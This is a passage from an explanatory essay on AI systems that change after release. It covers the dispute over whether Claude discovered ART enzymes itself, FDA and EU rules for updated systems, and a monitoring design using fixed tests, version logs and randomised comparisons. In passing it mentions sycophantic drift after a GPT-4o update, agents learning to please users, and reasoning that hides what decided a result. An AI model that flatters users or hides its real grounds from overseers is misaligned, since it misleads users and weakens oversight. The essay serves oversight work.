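In September 2026, people disputed whether an AI system had made a discovery itself or learned it from its users. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, reported that the company's model Claude had made a discovery in virus DNA "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, the basis of a well-known gene-editing method, also first attracted attention as an unusual pattern of repeated DNA.

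According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's researchers asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and 950 agents spent 21 hours searching. They picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. Anthropic named the group array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs. Nobody has yet established what they do.

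Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), first published in The New York Times, reports that he had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished manuscript about them. He and his colleagues had also shared their analysis of data from a 2022 experiment, the same data that Anthropic's agents retrieved and analysed. The newspaper reviewed messages, figures and other material that seem to show that Claude was extensively involved in his research.

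Mestre suspects that Anthropic used this information to train later models, but says he can't be sure. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his unpublished work. It adds that the company had credited earlier research with identifying the enzyme and claimed only to have recognised the repeats beside it.

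Neither side's evidence settles where the finding came from. Mestre's records can show that he knew about the repeats first and told Claude about them, but not that the information reached the model that ran the search. He also points out that the systems are rare and their RNA genes are hard to distinguish from random sequences, so he doubts that agents would find them so quickly. His suspicion is reasonable, but how strongly this supports it depends on how well the model spots such patterns in general.

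Anthropic's main evidence comes from the search. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA and recognising the repeats, and they link this to internal signals that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence supports the claim that Claude could have noticed the pattern without being told about it. But a model that had learned about these enzymes could also have examined the DNA and picked them out more quickly. As the loan experiment showed, written reasoning can leave out the information that decided the result.

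Mestre's conversations are only one possible source. A company he had advised filed a patent application in 2023 that included the enzymes, and such applications usually become public. He says his group identified the repeats more than a year before the dispute, so the application may not describe them. Other researchers had also heard about the work. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, and those examples or the instructions might have narrowed the search. Claude may also have found the repeats independently, as Anthropic claims.

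An independent reviewer would need several records to distinguish between these explanations:

- The training data for the model that ran the search, with dates and sources. The reviewer could look for Mestre's drafts, distinctive phrases from them and the DNA sequences he had shared.
- Mestre's conversations with Claude, with the dates and the data settings of his account, to establish what could have entered training and when.
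- The complete logs of the search, including the exact instructions, the five examples, every file and web page the agents opened, and how they chose the final 20.
- Records of who at Anthropic could read users' conversations, and who did.

Not finding a draft in the training data would be good evidence of its absence only if the reviewer's search could also recognise a paraphrase or summary. The reviewer could check this by adding paraphrased and summarised passages to a copy of the data and counting how many the search finds.

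An experiment could add to the records. The reviewer would repeat the search with a model whose training data ended before Mestre shared the repeats. An older model may simply be worse at the task, so the reviewer would also insert artificial repeats next to other enzymes and count how many it notices. If it finds both the artificial repeats and the ARTs, the later information was unnecessary. If it finds 40% of the artificial repeats but misses the ARTs in 20 independent searches, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, since

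0.6²⁰ ≈ 0.00004

provided that the ARTs are as easy to spot as the artificial repeats. A newer model that notices the artificial repeats at about the same rate but finds the ARTs much more often has probably learned something about ARTs in particular. The training records would still have to show from whom.

### Rules for systems that change after release

Regulators have a related problem, because a safety check applies only to the version they examined. A system could hardly learn in use if its manufacturer needed fresh approval for every change, but if no changes needed approval, the original approval would soon be little evidence that the system was safe.

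The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this in medical devices through predetermined change control plans. Congress created the legal basis in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025. A plan contains a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application.

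For a program that looks for tumours in scans, a plan might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, provided that the program still finds at least 90% of the tumours in a separate test set. The plan would not cover a change that made the program recommend treatment. If another manufacturer seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to one with such a plan, the law requires it to compare its device with the version from before the planned changes. Otherwise, a series of small changes could shift the standard.

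The EU AI Act has a similar exception. Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (a check that it meets the Act's requirements) after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider set it out at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation.

Article 15 also requires providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect its later inputs. Suppose the shop's agent suggests prices for second-hand lamps, the staff accept them, and the shop then trains the agent on the accepted prices. If the agent sets prices 5% too low relative to its training data in each round, then after four rounds they are at 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of their proper level. Its suggestions still agree closely with the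 shop's records, because the records contain its earlier suggestions. To detect the error, the shop needs prices from outside the loop, such as those from recent auctions.

These EU duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

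A programming assistant or an agent that looks up lamp prices would normally fall outside both sets of rules. For the systems they cover, the rules address whether a changed system is still acceptable, not what it learned or which feedback taught it. An advance plan also protects only against the problems it measures. The GPT-4o update might well have satisfied a plan based on OpenAI's existing tests, because none of them tracked sycophancy. Still, the rules call for limits and test procedures to be set before the change, and an overseer needs both to judge what a system learns while in use.

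### A monitoring design

The shop could monitor its agent with a set of fixed test tasks, a record of every version and a randomised comparison between versions.

The fixed tasks might be 200 questions with verified answers, including some with prices in cents, dollars and yen, some with false corrections and some that the agent has always got right. The overseer keeps them out of the training data and runs them before and after every update on a temporary copy of the agent, then deletes the copy's notes. Old questions become less typical of real use over time, so the overseer adds new ones every few months and also runs the previous version of the agent on them, to check whether a higher score is due to a better agent or easier questions.

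The version record identifies everything that can affect an answer: the weights, standing instructions, external memory, tools, token-sampling settings and database state. Each answer is logged with its version number. With a new model every five hours, as in Cursor's case, the agent could go through four or five versions a day, and a weekly average would mix more than 30. The overseer also keeps old versions working, for comparison and in case the shop has to go back to one. A business that rents its model may not be able to keep the old weights if the supplier withdraws them.

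For the randomised comparison, the shop assigns incoming questions by chance to different versions, so that each gets the same mix on average. Four versions can separate a lesson in the notes from one in the weights:

| | Notes cleared | Notes kept |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 60% right | 66% right |
| New weights | 63% right | 70% right |

In this invented example, the notes add 6 points with the old weights and 7 with the new ones. Training adds 3 points without the notes and 4 with them. The comparison measures the gain over a reset baseline on real questions, and the changing mix of questions can't produce that gain.

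Small gains take a lot of data to detect. To have an 80% chance of recognising a rise from 60% to 66%, using the usual 5% threshold, the shop needs about 1,000 questions for each version. It may also have to assign whole users instead of single questions, because people who switch between versions may carry habits from one to the other. One person's questions tend to resemble each other, so they aren't independent. If each user asks m questions and the results for one user have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

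1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 questions per user and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and the shop needs almost 2,000 questions per version.

A cheaper method is to let a reset copy answer the same questions in the background, so that no customer receives its answers, which may be worse. The copy must not be able to change the database. This method can't show how the agent affects its users, since they never see the copy's answers. Detecting the effects that OpenAI found after its update, such as encouraging impulsive actions, would require comparing groups of users over a longer period.

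Whichever comparison the shop uses, someone has to check which answers were right. The overseer can draw a random sample of answers from each version and check the prices against the suppliers' invoices without knowing which version gave which answer. The log should also record users' ratings as a separate measure. If ratings rise while accuracy in the checked sample stays the same, the agent may have learned to please its users.

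The overseer decides in advance what result will stop an update, for example a 3-point fall in accuracy or any statistically significant increase in the share of false corrections the agent accepts. The overseer also asks manual testers to describe anything that seems odd, and turns their descriptions into new test tasks before the release. At OpenAI, that would have meant working out how to measure what testers noticed when they said the model felt slightly off.
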